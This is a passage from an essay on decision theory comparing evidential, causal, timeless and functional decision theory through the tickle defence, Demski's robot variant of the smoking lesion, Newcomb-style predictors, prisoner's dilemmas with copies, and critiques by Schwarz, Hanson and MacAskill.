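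One commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* applies this to people who use an evidential rule, E. Anyone who knows that they use E should look only at the record of other people who use it. If E recommends chocolate, all of these people eat it, and the program has given half of them the Chocolate Soda. Eating chocolate is therefore no evidence that they will get the million, and they might as well eat vanilla for the extra thousand. So E can't recommend chocolate. The commenter adds that the argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because if everyone who uses E takes one box, the predictor foresees it and fills box B for all of them.

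This argument has a gap. If everyone who uses E eats vanilla, the group's record can't show how likely a chocolate eater is to have drunk the Chocolate Soda. It can only show this if a few members eat chocolate by accident or impulse. Suppose 10 members in 1,000 do, and the Chocolate Soda caused all ten lapses. The other 490 Chocolate Soda drinkers are then among the 990 who eat vanilla. Chocolate would look worth $1,000,000 and vanilla about $496,000, so an evidential chooser who counted themselves with the ten would eat chocolate. To avoid this, they must know that, unlike those ten, they would be eating chocolate on purpose, which again depends on what they know about their own reasons.

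Pallas instead replies that the soda might affect how people reason. It could make evidential arguments attractive to most Chocolate Soda drinkers and causal arguments attractive to most Vanilla Soda drinkers. Suppose it does this for 90% of each group, and everyone follows the argument that attracts them. Half of all the subjects then eat chocolate and both 90% figures hold, even though every subject has thought carefully about decision theory. Pallas is right that this involves no contradiction. It is also consistent with the total-probability equation, because 90% of the evidential reasoners, and no longer half, had the Chocolate Soda.

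But a drinker who finds the evidential argument attractive can already be 90% confident, from that attraction alone, that they had the Chocolate Soda. If the soda works only by making arguments attractive, the flavour they eat is no further evidence, so they should eat vanilla, like a drinker who has noticed a craving. The correlation can therefore last only as long as evidential reasoners overlook their attraction to the argument as evidence about their soda.

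### The tickle defence

That is a version of Eells's tickle defence, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed also endorses. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, names Richard Jeffrey alongside Eells as an evidentialist who tried to bring evidential decision theory closer to causal intuitions. According to Schwarz's discussion of Ahmed's work in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the defence starts with the question of how the gene in the smoking problem makes people smoke.

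Suppose that the gene or lesion does so by making people want to smoke. A person who knows that they love smoking already has the bad news. If only people with the lesion love smoking, this person's chance of cancer is 99% whether they smoke or not. Using the earlier payoffs, smoking is worth $11,000 to them and refraining is worth $10,000, so an evidential chooser smokes. In symbols, if *t* is what the chooser knows about their own desires, *a* is the act and *v* is the upstream cause, the defence claims that

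p(v | a, t) = p(v | t)

This holds only if the cause influences the act solely through things the chooser knows about. If the lesion also made people reach for a cigarette without thinking, or made arguments for smoking seem better than they are, the act would still be evidence of the lesion even after the chooser accounted for their desires.

The soda drinker cannot detect the desire, so they would need Eells's longer version, the meta-tickle defence, which starts from a tentative decision. Suppose first leanings match the soda 90% of the time, and a drinker leans towards chocolate. The leaning makes them 90% confident that they had the Chocolate Soda. If their final choice would give them no further evidence about the soda, vanilla is now worth $1,000 more, so they switch. The calculation behind the switch would come out the same after either soda, so switching gives them no new evidence,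 and they eat vanilla. A drinker who first leans towards vanilla becomes 90% confident that they had the Vanilla Soda and also eats vanilla.

If the drinker suspects that the soda also influences whether they follow through on the switch, their final act is still evidence about which soda they drank. If eating chocolate rather than vanilla would raise the probability of the Chocolate Soda by more than a tenth of a percentage point, that increase outweighs the thousand dollars. The drinker is then drawn back to chocolate, has a new leaning to take into account, and may never settle on a choice.

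Eells concluded that the defence also leads an evidential chooser to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because they can already infer from their leaning what the predictor probably foresaw. Yudkowsky would like a version that recommends chewing gum and taking one box. An evidential chooser could get both answers by using the defence only for gum, but they would need a reason for treating the two cases differently, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody has formalised one.

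Pallas objects that the tickle defence changes the problem. In the original story the gene makes people choose to chew gum, and in the new one it makes them feel an urge to. A commenter on the same post replies that the original story may not make sense for someone who follows EDT. That person acts on their preferences and beliefs, so a hidden cause can affect the choice by changing their preferences. If they can observe their preferences, the tickle defence works. Otherwise the cause must interfere with the decision rule itself, and it is then unclear what it means to ask what EDT recommends to someone who may not be following it.

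### Robots that cannot inspect their preferences

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski (2017) accepts that the usual smoking problem is badly posed. In it, people with the lesion are assumed to smoke more, but evidential choosers who understand the problem don't smoke. Demski therefore constructs a case that evidential choosers could face.

A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the others lose 1 because of the expense. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers destroys every one of them, whether it smokes or not, and a robot loses 100 if it is destroyed. All the robots know this, but they cannot see the list. Each robot has one component that holds its beliefs and another that uses those beliefs and the robot's utilities to calculate what to do. The first component has no information about the utilities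 and cannot observe the second. A robot can therefore learn what it likes only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

The payoffs for a smoke-lover are:

| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Does not smoke | −100 | 0 |

Smoking is worth 10 more in both columns, so a causal smoke-lover smokes. An evidential smoke-lover's choice depends on what the other robots do. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random. If smoke-lovers smoked only on those occasions, as the other robots do, smoking would not be evidence of anything, and smoke-lovers would prefer to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction, and they would prefer not to.

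The smoke-lovers end up smoking slightly more often than chance. A commenter worked out the frequencies and confirmed them with a simulation. With equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others, so they make up 60% of the smokers. Smoking is then worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50 to a smoke-lover, the same as not smoking, which is worth 0.5 × (−100). The smoke-lovers nearly always abstain, and each time they give up 10 units without making destruction any less likely.

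The robots all use the same rule and know the same facts about their situation, so they are a counterexample to the claim that a correlation cannot survive among people who reason alike. Their computations differ because the rule takes different utilities as input for each of the two kinds of robot. The soda drinker's hidden desire works similarly if it affects the drinker's calculation without appearing among their beliefs. The correlation can be very weak, since the smoke-lovers in this example smoke only a little more often than the other robots.

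Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but thinks that people may be ignorant of their own values in a similar way. Demski also suggests a general reason for preferring CDT. A chooser who knew every input to their decision would get the same advice from both rules. When some inputs are hidden, CDT ignores the correlations that knowing them would have screened off.

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* disputes this with different payoffs. In the commenter's example, a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it and loses 90 if not, while abstaining is worth 0 either way. Robots of the other kind always lose 100 by smoking, so they never smoke on purpose. An evidential smoke-lover infers from its own smoking that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed, and correctly values smoking at close to 10. A causal smoke-lover that thinks each kind equally likely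 values smoking at −40 and abstains. The commenter blames the set-up for both failures. The robot is unsure which kind it is, but it uses a smoke-lover's utilities even when considering that it might not be one. If it used each kind's own utilities when considering that kind, it would learn nothing about itself from the calculation. Another commenter defends the causal robot, because abstaining is the best choice given its beliefs.

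### Conditioning on the output

An evidential chooser could also keep the rule but condition on something else. Shortly after Yudkowsky posted the recipe for timeless decision theory in 2009, Wei Dai pointed out that the theory intervenes on the output of the chooser's computation, whereas his own proposal could work without such an intervention. The chooser would suppose that the program S behaves according to a certain strategy, then work out what else is probably true. Dai called this an "evidential" form of the theory, thought it looked simpler, and asked what the causal form added.

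If it is certain which computation the drinker is carrying out, the causal form makes no difference in the soda problem. The drinker may not know what the computation will return, but its output is unconnected to the program that assigned the sodas. Whether one conditions or intervenes on the output being chocolate, the chance of the Chocolate Soda stays at 50%, and vanilla is worth $1,000 more.

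The two methods can differ when the soda is a selector. Suppose, as before, that Chocolate Soda drinkers carry out a computation K and Vanilla Soda drinkers carry out L. A drinker doesn't know which one they have, and hasn't worked out what either returns. From what they know of the two computations, they give K a 90% chance of returning chocolate and L a 10% chance. If they now learn that "my computation returns chocolate", Bayes's rule gives the probability that they are carrying out K:

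(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

K goes with the Chocolate Soda, so conditioning on this output brings back the evidential values for the flavours. Intervening on the output leaves the chance of K at 50%:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on "my computation's output" | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Intervene on "my computation's output" | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The evidence comes from the word "my". If the drinker conditions on "K returns chocolate" instead, they learn something about K but nothing about which soda they drank. In Dai's proposal, the program knows its own source code, so it would suppose something about a named program. A drinker who knew their own source code would know whether they were running K or L, and therefore which soda they had drunk. They would then eat vanilla for the same reason as someone who can feel the craving.

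A drinker without that knowledge can still condition on the outputs of K and L together. No pair of outputs is evidence about the soda, because the program assigned the soda without regard to either. The best pair is vanilla for both, worth $501,000 on average. Conditioning this way amounts to choosing a policy from a standpoint before the soda. One reply to Dai suggested that conditioning and intervening might not differ for a theory that never updates on its observations. Demski offers the robots as a counterexample, because an evidential robot has no earlier standpoint that would help it. The drinkers all want money, whichever soda they had, but the two kinds of robot want different things, so a robot choosing for both would first have to decide whose utilities to use.

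## How other instances of the computation enter expected utility

Other instances of the chooser's computation matter when something the chooser cares about depends on what those instances do. In the soda trial, other people may carry out the same computation as the drinker, but what they eat doesn't affect the drinker's money. Andy's payoff does depend on another instance, because the experimenters fill box B only if their simulated copy of Andy takes that box alone.

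Under Yudkowsky's rule, Andy compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, because he supposes that a different output would change the copy's choice as well as his own. A causal chooser who thinks the copy is 60% likely to have taken one box keeps that probability fixed and compares $600,000 for taking one box with $601,000 for taking both.

The gum problem also has many instances of one computation, since everyone with the gene CGTA carries out X. The other carriers affect Louie's calculation only if he cares about their deaths as well as his own. Among a million carriers, 990,000 would die if X returned "avoid gum" and 890,000 if it returned "chew gum". The output therefore makes a difference of 100,000 deaths, and Louie's own chewing accounts for 0.1 of an expected death.

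### A predictor who may not be running the computation

Now let Andy be unsure whether the experimenters simulated him at all. With probability *r* they ran his computation and followed its output. Otherwise they used some method that has no connection with the output and that fills box B with probability *b*. The two outputs are worth:

- One box: $1,000,000 × r + $1,000,000 × (1 − r)b
- Both boxes: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r)b

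The last term is the same in both lines, so taking one box is better if 1,000,000*r* is more than 1,000, or *r* is more than 0.001. The value of *b* makes no difference, because experimenters who ignore the output are equally generous whatever it is.

The predictor's accuracy differs from *r*. If the experimenters toss a coin whenever they don't simulate, they are right in (1 + *r*)/2 of all games. The threshold then corresponds to an accuracy of 50.05%, and the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume corresponds to *r* = 0.98, which gives their values of $990,000 and $11,000. But a predictor could also be right 99% of the time with *r* at zero, for instance by looking for a gene that makes people inclined to take one box. A timeless chooser should take one box if the predictor uses simulation with *r* = 0.98 and both if the predictor looks for the gene, so the chooser needs to know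 how a predictor works as well as how often the predictor is right.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same method works for a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. With probability *r* the other player carries out the same computation. Otherwise the other player cooperates with probability *c*, whatever this computation returns.

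- Cooperate: 5r + (1 − r) × 5c
- Defect: r + (1 − r) × (5c + 1)

Cooperating gains four points against another instance, which would otherwise have defected too, and loses one point against anybody else. Its expected advantage is therefore 5*r* − 1, which is positive when *r* is above 0.2. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a formal version of it. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) uses Bayesian networks to argue that both older rules fail systematically on aspects of the prisoner's dilemma and on problems like Newcomb's.

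Here *c* drops out only because defecting gains one point whether the other player cooperates or defects. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 6, the threshold would be 0.2 when unrelated players always defect and 3/7 (about 0.43) when they always cooperate. The chooser would then need to estimate how often unrelated players cooperate, as well as *r*.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the dilemma prizes that make its connection to Newcomb's problem clear. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. If a prisoner leaves it, the partner receives a million dollars in an opaque box. Cooperating with another instance gains $999,000, while cooperating with anyone else loses $1,000. The threshold is again r = 0.001, with the partner in the predictor's place. Lewis favoured taking the thousand, which he called "ratting" because he considered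 it rational.

### Drawing an imperfect predictor

The calculations so far assume that a predictor runs either exactly the chooser's computation or something unrelated. A good predictor might do neither.

Yudkowsky starts with predictors who take reliable shortcuts. In a well-known story, a teacher tells the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss finds the answer, 5,050, without doing the additions. A predictor could similarly skip any part of Andy's thinking that provably can't affect his decision. Her answer would have to equal his, so one output node could represent both. If Andy doesn't know which of several computations she runs, he can add a selector for her that picks a matching computation with probability *r*.

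A predictor who only approximates Andy is harder to draw. Perhaps Andy will choose in a green room, and she runs a million simulations of him in rooms of other colours. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, she can predict with 99.9% confidence that the real one will too. One shared output node would make her infallible. Two unconnected nodes would make her prediction independent of his choice, which her record rules out. Yudkowsky instead draws an arrow from Andy's output node to an ordinary physical variable for the prediction:

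box B ← prediction ← output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

The first arrow out of the output node carries a probability of error. It points towards the prediction because the predictor would change her simulation if Andy's computation were different, whereas Andy's behaviour would not change if she altered her simulation. Let *f* be the chance that box B is full if the output is "one box", and *g* the chance if it is "both boxes". One-boxing is then better by

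$1,000,000 × (f − g) − $1,000

so *f* − *g* takes over the role of *r*. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time about either output, it is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98.

Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", because such graphs suit physical mechanisms better than mathematics. If A causes B and B causes C, someone who knows A may still learn more about C by looking at B, but if A proves B and B proves C, then A alone proves C. The relation between Andy's computation and an approximation of it that takes less computation is mathematical, but the arrow represents it as a noisy causal link. The theory also doesn't specify how to find *f* and *g*. Yudkowsky would abandon the arrow if someone found a case where it led a chooser to imagine a world that the chooser could see was inconsistent.

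Even a very weak dependence belongs in the calculation. The threshold of 0.001 gives no support to the view, held by some philosophers, that one-boxing is rational only if the predictor is infallible. Yudkowsky argues that CDT gets the quantities wrong even if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions to a degree of only 0.0001. In Newcomb's problem a dependence that small is worth $100, so taking both boxes is still better, but by $900 rather than the $1,000 that CDT calculates. If the agent were deciding how much money to put into each of several plans, even an error this small could change the best amount.

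### Nozick's question

Nozick challenged one-boxers to name a difference that explains why people should follow the dominance principle in the gum problem but not in Newcomb's problem. He favoured taking both boxes, but he did not think that one-boxers had to give in if they couldn't find such a difference. Dominance seems less clearly right in Newcomb's problem than in the gum problem, and someone who argues from the gum problem to Newcomb's problem should explain why only the first is clear.

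Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor models how the chooser decides and a lesion doesn't. Their answer is hard to test by comparing Newcomb's problem with the gum problem, because the two differ in so many other ways. It is easy to test on the soda trial by changing only how the experimenters assign the sodas.

Before handing out the sodas, they now sometimes simulate the drinker choosing an ice cream. If the simulated drinker eats chocolate, the real one gets the Chocolate Soda, and if the simulated drinker eats vanilla, the real one gets the Vanilla Soda. They do this with probability *r* and otherwise use the pseudo-random program. The prizes are the same as before, and the soda is still in the drinker's stomach by the time they choose. Assume for now that drinkers always eat the flavour that their computation returns. The two outputs are worth:

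- Chocolate: $500,000 + $500,000r
- Vanilla: $501,000 − $500,000r

Chocolate is better if *r* is above 0.001, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. At *r* = 0 the flavours have the values that timeless and causal choosers give them in the original trial. At *r* = 0.8 chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, the values EDT gives them in the original trial. 90% of the people whose computations return chocolate then get the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those whose computations return vanilla get the Vanilla Soda, so nobody could tell this trial from the original by the statistics alone.

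| | Program assigns every soda | Simulation assigns 80% of sodas |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| CDT | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| TDT | Vanilla | Chocolate |

The correlation now has a different source. In the original trial it ran from the soda to the choice. In the new one, the drinker's output has one arrow to the real choice and another to the simulated choice, which settles the soda:

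soda ← simulated choice ← output of the drinker's computation → real choice

This argument changes little if the soda can also override the drinker's decision. When it did so in 80% of cases in the original trial, vanilla was only $200 better than chocolate. Now chocolate would be the better choice if *r* were just above 0.0002.

This is a clear structural difference of the kind Nozick asked for. A causal theorist can accept it and still deny that it should affect anyone's choice, because the drinker has already swallowed the soda in both trials.

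### What causal theorists reply

The simplest causal reply is that an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman in a prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin, who reasons as she does but sits in a separate room. If she follows causal decision theory, she concludes that nothing she does will affect the twin and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Andy can make the same argument with more confidence, because his copy finished choosing before he began.

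Andy might still take one box on causal grounds if he can't tell whether he is the original or the simulation. Let *h* be his probability that he is the simulation, and suppose he wants the original Andy to have the money. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the experimenters to put a million dollars in box B. If he is the original, taking one box costs him $1,000. So he should take one box if 1,000,000*h* is more than 1,000(1 − *h*), which again puts the threshold at about 0.001. But this argument works only if the predictor's simulation has experiences like Andy's own, so it doesn't apply when the predictor uses a shortcut instead.

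Gibbard and Harper explained the one-boxers' wealth by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. The philosopher James Joyce added an exchange, which Yudkowsky quotes, between Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits she wishes she were the type to refuse it. She says she envies Irene's options, since Irene had a million dollars waiting for her, but that this doesn't make Irene's choice a good one.

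Yudkowsky accepts that a predictor could reward bad reasoning. She might fill box B only for people who pick whatever comes first in the alphabet, and nobody should conclude that alphabetical order is a sound basis for decisions. But Newcomb's predictor pays for the decision, however the chooser arrives at it. Somebody who takes one box for a silly reason gets the million, and so does somebody who takes it after careful thought. Rachel's wish to be like Irene comes down to a wish to be someone who takes one box. (Nozick's original predictor doesn't quite meet this standard, because she leaves box B empty for anyone she expects to toss a coin.)

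This reply separates Newcomb's problem from the alphabet case, but a causal theorist can question the standard of fairness behind it. Yudkowsky grants that no rule does better than CDT when payoffs depend only on acts people have already performed. A causal theorist may say that only those problems test how well someone chooses. On that view, a predictor who acts on a forecast has given people different problems, and Rachel solved hers correctly.

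Parfit's hitchhiker makes it harder to dismiss such problems as rigged. Somebody is stranded in a desert, and a passing driver will take them to the city only if she expects them to pay her when they arrive. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the payment is $1,000, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal chooser would have nothing to gain by paying once in the city, and the driver can tell this in advance, so she drives on. She takes only people she expects to pay because she wants to cover her costs and make a profit, not because she wants to reward irrationality.

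Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests that we can also get the benefits of cooperation by keeping CDT and changing what people care about. In Schwarz's example, Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each spends five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each spends one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky confesses. If she cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own, she compares total years. When the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence makes the total two years instead of ten. When the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever Twinky does, so silence is never worse and sometimes better.

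This would be a sensible way to design a creature that has to live among others like it. It leaves open what a Twinky who cares only about herself should do. Schwarz's considerate causal chooser would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz considers this a minor loss because people almost never face that problem.

### Deterministic twins

Both causal replies are harder to apply if the twins are deterministic programs. Suppose they are exact copies that receive identical inputs in distant rooms, and each cares only about its own money. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Nobody predicts anything or rewards irrationality. A causal twin wouldn't gain anything by wondering which twin it is, because in either room sending the million benefits only the other twin.

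The remaining reply is that one twin's act doesn't affect the other's. This reply depends on comparing all four combinations of choices, but the two in which the twins choose differently can't occur unless a machine breaks down. A causal twin who is 90% sure that the other will take the thousand values sending the million at $100,000 and taking the thousand at $101,000. Neither figure is close to what the twin can expect, because a twin who sends always ends up with $1,000,000 and a twin who takes always ends up with $1,000.

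If the agent took its own leaning into account, as the causal chooser did with the side bet, it would correct the second figure to $1,000 but reduce the first, the value of sending, to zero. The causal theorist would then have to defend that zero, which means imagining that two faultless runs of the same program on the same input give different results.

The twin case is therefore a strong argument against CDT. It doesn't help to choose between EDT and TDT, because a twin who follows EDT also sends the million. It also doesn't settle how similar two choosers must be before one should count the other's act. Copying errors and differences in input would bring *r* below 1, but with these prizes *r* could fall very far before taking the thousand became the better choice.

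### A father who faced the same choice

Counting other instances of the computation can also make a chooser worse off. In Schwarz's Procreation case, someone is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make their life miserable. They have reason to think that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that they would never have been born. They would much rather exist in misery than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child.

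To see how the father enters the calculation, suppose a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life 20 and never existing 0. With probability *r*, the father's choice came from the same computation; otherwise, he had a child regardless.

- Have a child: 20
- Remain childless: 100 × (1 − r)

Having the child has the higher expected utility if *r* is above 0.8. A causal chooser compares 20 for having the child with 100 for remaining childless, and remains childless, because the father has already made his decision and the chooser exists.

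An FDT chooser also sets aside a known fact in the transparent Newcomb problem, by leaving $1,000 behind while looking at a full box B. But that predictor filled the box because of what she foresaw this particular person doing, whereas the father foresaw nothing about his child's decision. Schwarz argues that FDT counts more than the effects of the chooser's own disposition. The chooser supposes that FDT *in general* recommends a certain choice, and this supposition also covers everyone else who has used FDT on the same problem.

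This undercuts a common argument for FDT, that people with its dispositions are treated better and so do better in life. Schwarz considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that will collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime. If the father has already followed FDT and had a child, the engineer should make that child a causal chooser, who will benefit from the father's decision without making the same sacrifice for the next generation. A defender of FDT can correctly reply that a family in which everybody reasoned like this would have died out, but that argument is about the whole line of instances, and the engineer is building only one of them.

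### Submitting a causal program

In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes a designer who faces this sort of choice. Two programs already run TDT and cannot modify themselves. The designer submits a third program, and the first two read its source code. A random draw then picks two of the three to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 6, 0 and 1 used above. Neither player knows which opponent it has.

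If the designer submits a CDT program, it will defect. Each TDT program has an even chance of meeting the other TDT program or the CDT one. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so the TDT programs cooperate. Here *r* is 0.5, above the threshold of 0.2. The CDT program therefore gets 6 whenever it plays. A TDT program in its place would have got 5, since all three would have cooperated.

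So the designer should submit CDT, and a designer who follows TDT will agree. Dai adds that if a TDT program had to play but could rewrite itself first, it would turn itself into something that defects. The other two can't rewrite themselves, so they couldn't make a matching decision. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's claim that TDT is reflectively consistent, meaning that someone who uses it would not want to replace it with another rule.

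Yudkowsky replied that he had made the claim only for problems where other parties respond to what the chooser decides. In Dai's game, the fixed programs respond to how the chooser's decision depends on theirs. If a TDT program defects, the other TDT programs defect with it and it gets 1. If a CDT program defects, the TDT programs still cooperate and it gets 6. The same move has different payoffs for the two programs, so the game falls outside the class of problems he meant. This is a fair reading of his original claim, but in giving it he concedes that the class leaves out some games that are easy to describe.

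He also wondered why two of the programs were TDT if sensible designers submit CDT. If the designers of all three programs reasoned alike, they would all submit CDT and get 1 each, or all submit TDT and get 5 each, so a TDT designer would submit TDT. Defecting benefits only someone whose reasons the others don't share. Yudkowsky thought that a small group of players who reason alike might still benefit from defecting, because their decision affects only a few of their possible opponents. With Dai's payoffs, the group would have to make up less than a fifth of the opponents its members might meet. But if every small group defects because it is small, they are all using the same argument and together form one large group.

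The fixed programs might also threaten to defect against everyone if the designer submits CDT. Under this threat, the designer would get 1 by submitting CDT and 5 by submitting TDT, and so would submit TDT. But carrying out the threat would reduce each fixed program's average from 2.5 to 1. The threat would work only if the designer's choice depended on it and not the other way around. Yudkowsky listed who "acts first" in such cases as an open problem.

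*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) revisits Dai's example with 99 agents who follow logical decision theories, the family that includes TDT and FDT, and one who follows CDT. With the payoffs above and random pairing, the 99 average about 4.95 each by cooperating, while the CDT agent gets 6. If the 99 defected, they would get 1 each.

In the counterargument, a causal agent and a logical agent each see a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, a predictor bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the logical agent's algorithm would return "pick it up". The logical agent therefore has an excellent reason to leave the money there. The causal agent can take it and end up $20 richer, but only because no orphanage depended on its output. In the same way, the 99 cooperators are choosing the best output available to them, though a designer who can enter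 one program among them should still enter a causal one.

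## Which physical processes run the same algorithm

The tournament story states that 99 agents follow a logical decision theory and one does not. Outside such stories, a chooser has to find out who shares their computation, and the choice can depend on the answer. TDT and FDT both take account of correlations that come through a shared computation and ignore those that come through an upstream cause. In the soda trial, given the same 90% statistics, the drinker should choose chocolate if the experimenters usually assign the sodas by simulating the drinker, and vanilla if a pseudo-random program assigns them. The theories therefore could not determine which ice cream to eat if there were no fact about whether a machine in the laboratory was running the drinker's computation.

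### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) relies on the same notion.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with calculators. A scribe in Paris, who need not know how to add, writes down what a calculator shows. Her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. Causal dependence is therefore a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so their colours are merely correlated. By contrast, two calculators on opposite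 sides of the universe might agree on every sum without a common cause, because humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately.

An FDT chooser compares two acts by imagining changes in everything that subjunctively depends on the output, and in nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A word that occurs five times on a page is one type with five tokens. CDT varies only one token, the particular act, while FDT varies the type, which also has tokens wherever somebody has accurately modelled the chooser. Errors in a model weaken the dependence but don't remove it.

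This definition separates a predictor from a lesion for anyone who already knows what each one computes, but it gives no method for working that out from their physical parts. A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so a predictor who takes shortcuts still computes the chooser's function if her answers always match the chooser's. However, somebody has to say what the inputs and answers are, and the critics object to this step.

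### Dividing a person into program and data

In *What Program Are You?* (2009), a LessWrong post about the new decision theories then under discussion there, the economist Robin Hanson objects that no unique program corresponds to a physical object. One can describe any object as a program running on data, but there are vastly many ways to divide the program from the data. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its data are the arrangement of its particles. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is its own program, with no data.

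Who counts as an instance of an algorithm depends on how the algorithm is described. In the earlier one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better choice if the opponent has more than a 20% chance of running the chooser's computation. Suppose there are 100 possible opponents. One is an exact copy of the chooser, 29 use the same rule to evaluate the game but have different memories, and 70 act out of habit.

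| What the chooser takes the program to be | Opponents who run it | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| The rule together with the chooser's memories | 1 | −0.95 |
| The rule alone | 30 | +0.5 |
| The laws of physics | 100 | +4 |

The last row must be wrong, because the 70 will follow their habits whatever the chooser concludes. The mistake is confusing an algorithm with a computation, since the laws of physics give different results for different arrangements of particles.

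Once all the inputs are fixed, it no longer matters where the line between program and data falls. At both of Hanson's extremes, another object carries out the same computation only if it is an exact physical duplicate. Even a very good copy would fail that test, because no two brains or computers match particle for particle. To count anyone else as running the same algorithm, a chooser must therefore decide which details to leave out of the description.

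### Details that do not affect the output

Yudkowsky's example of the predictor who simulates Andy in rooms of other colours suggests that two processes can count as running the same algorithm when their inputs differ only in ways that don't change the result. Andy's sensory inputs differ between rooms, so strictly speaking these are different computations. Suppose he knows that the colour matters but not how. In a red room he thinks he should take the red into account, can't see what follows from it, and takes one box. In a blue room he does the same with blue. The colour enters his reasoning without changing the result, so a description of the computation can omit it. If Andy knew that only the real chooser gets a green room, the colour might well change his answer, and the description would have to include it.

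This answers much of Hanson's objection. A chooser may ignore a difference if varying it would not change the output. Whether it would depends on the reasoning, regardless of what anyone calls program or data. In the dilemma above, the 29 opponents count as running the same algorithm if people with their memories would reach the chooser's conclusion, which one could investigate.

Two processes can give the same answer to one problem while running different algorithms. Somebody who answers "one box" to every question agrees with Andy about Newcomb's problem by luck. If box A held $2,000,000, Andy would take both boxes, but the other person would still say "one box". So we have to compare answers across a range of problems, and the theory doesn't specify how wide that range should be.

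The comparison also assumes that the reasoning is fairly stable. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who objects that a few neurons could tip the decision either way. Suppose that 70% of slightly varied Andys take one box and 30% take both, with chance variations independent between Andys. A single simulation would then match the real Andy only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the predictor would do better by always guessing "one box". Yudkowsky doesn't expect this instability in people who choose for good reasons, since they ignore things like the exact temperature of the room. He adds that a philosopher who raises this objection probably has strong enough opinions about Newcomb's problem to be easy to predict.

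The result in Schwarz's Procreation case also depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. In this case, a child has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The FDT formula uses the chooser's observations to help identify the function. Father and child have observed different things, so strictly they evaluate different functions, and the child can remain childless and have the better life. They evaluate the same function only if the child treats the differences between their lives as irrelevant. Yudkowsky did something similar in the gum problem, when he treated Mary's question and Norman's as the same. A defender of FDT who insists on the strict reading to avoid Procreation would also have to give up Yudkowsky's argument, and could no longer say that twins run the same algorithm unless they are perfect copies.

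In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the theory doesn't use a narrower supposition, that the chooser is the kind of agent who chooses a given act in the present problem. This concerns only the chooser's own dispositions. It would still cover a predictor who has examined those dispositions, but apparently not the father or a twin in a separate room, so the chooser wouldn't have to work out who else runs the algorithm. Schwarz can accept leaving out the twin because he thinks twins should confess, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up one of the main results they wanted from the theory.

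### Calculators with opposite minus signs

Leaving out irrelevant details requires knowing what a system's outputs are. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that this is a matter of interpretation. It compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreign convention is to mark positive numbers with a minus sign, they run the same algorithm with different notation. MacAskill holds that, beyond the two physical processes, there is no fact about which algorithm either calculator is really running.

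If so, whether a predictor who simulates the chooser is running the chooser's algorithm also depends on how we interpret the simulation's symbols. FDT recommends taking one box if she is and both if she isn't, so MacAskill concludes that the theory's advice is deeply indeterminate.

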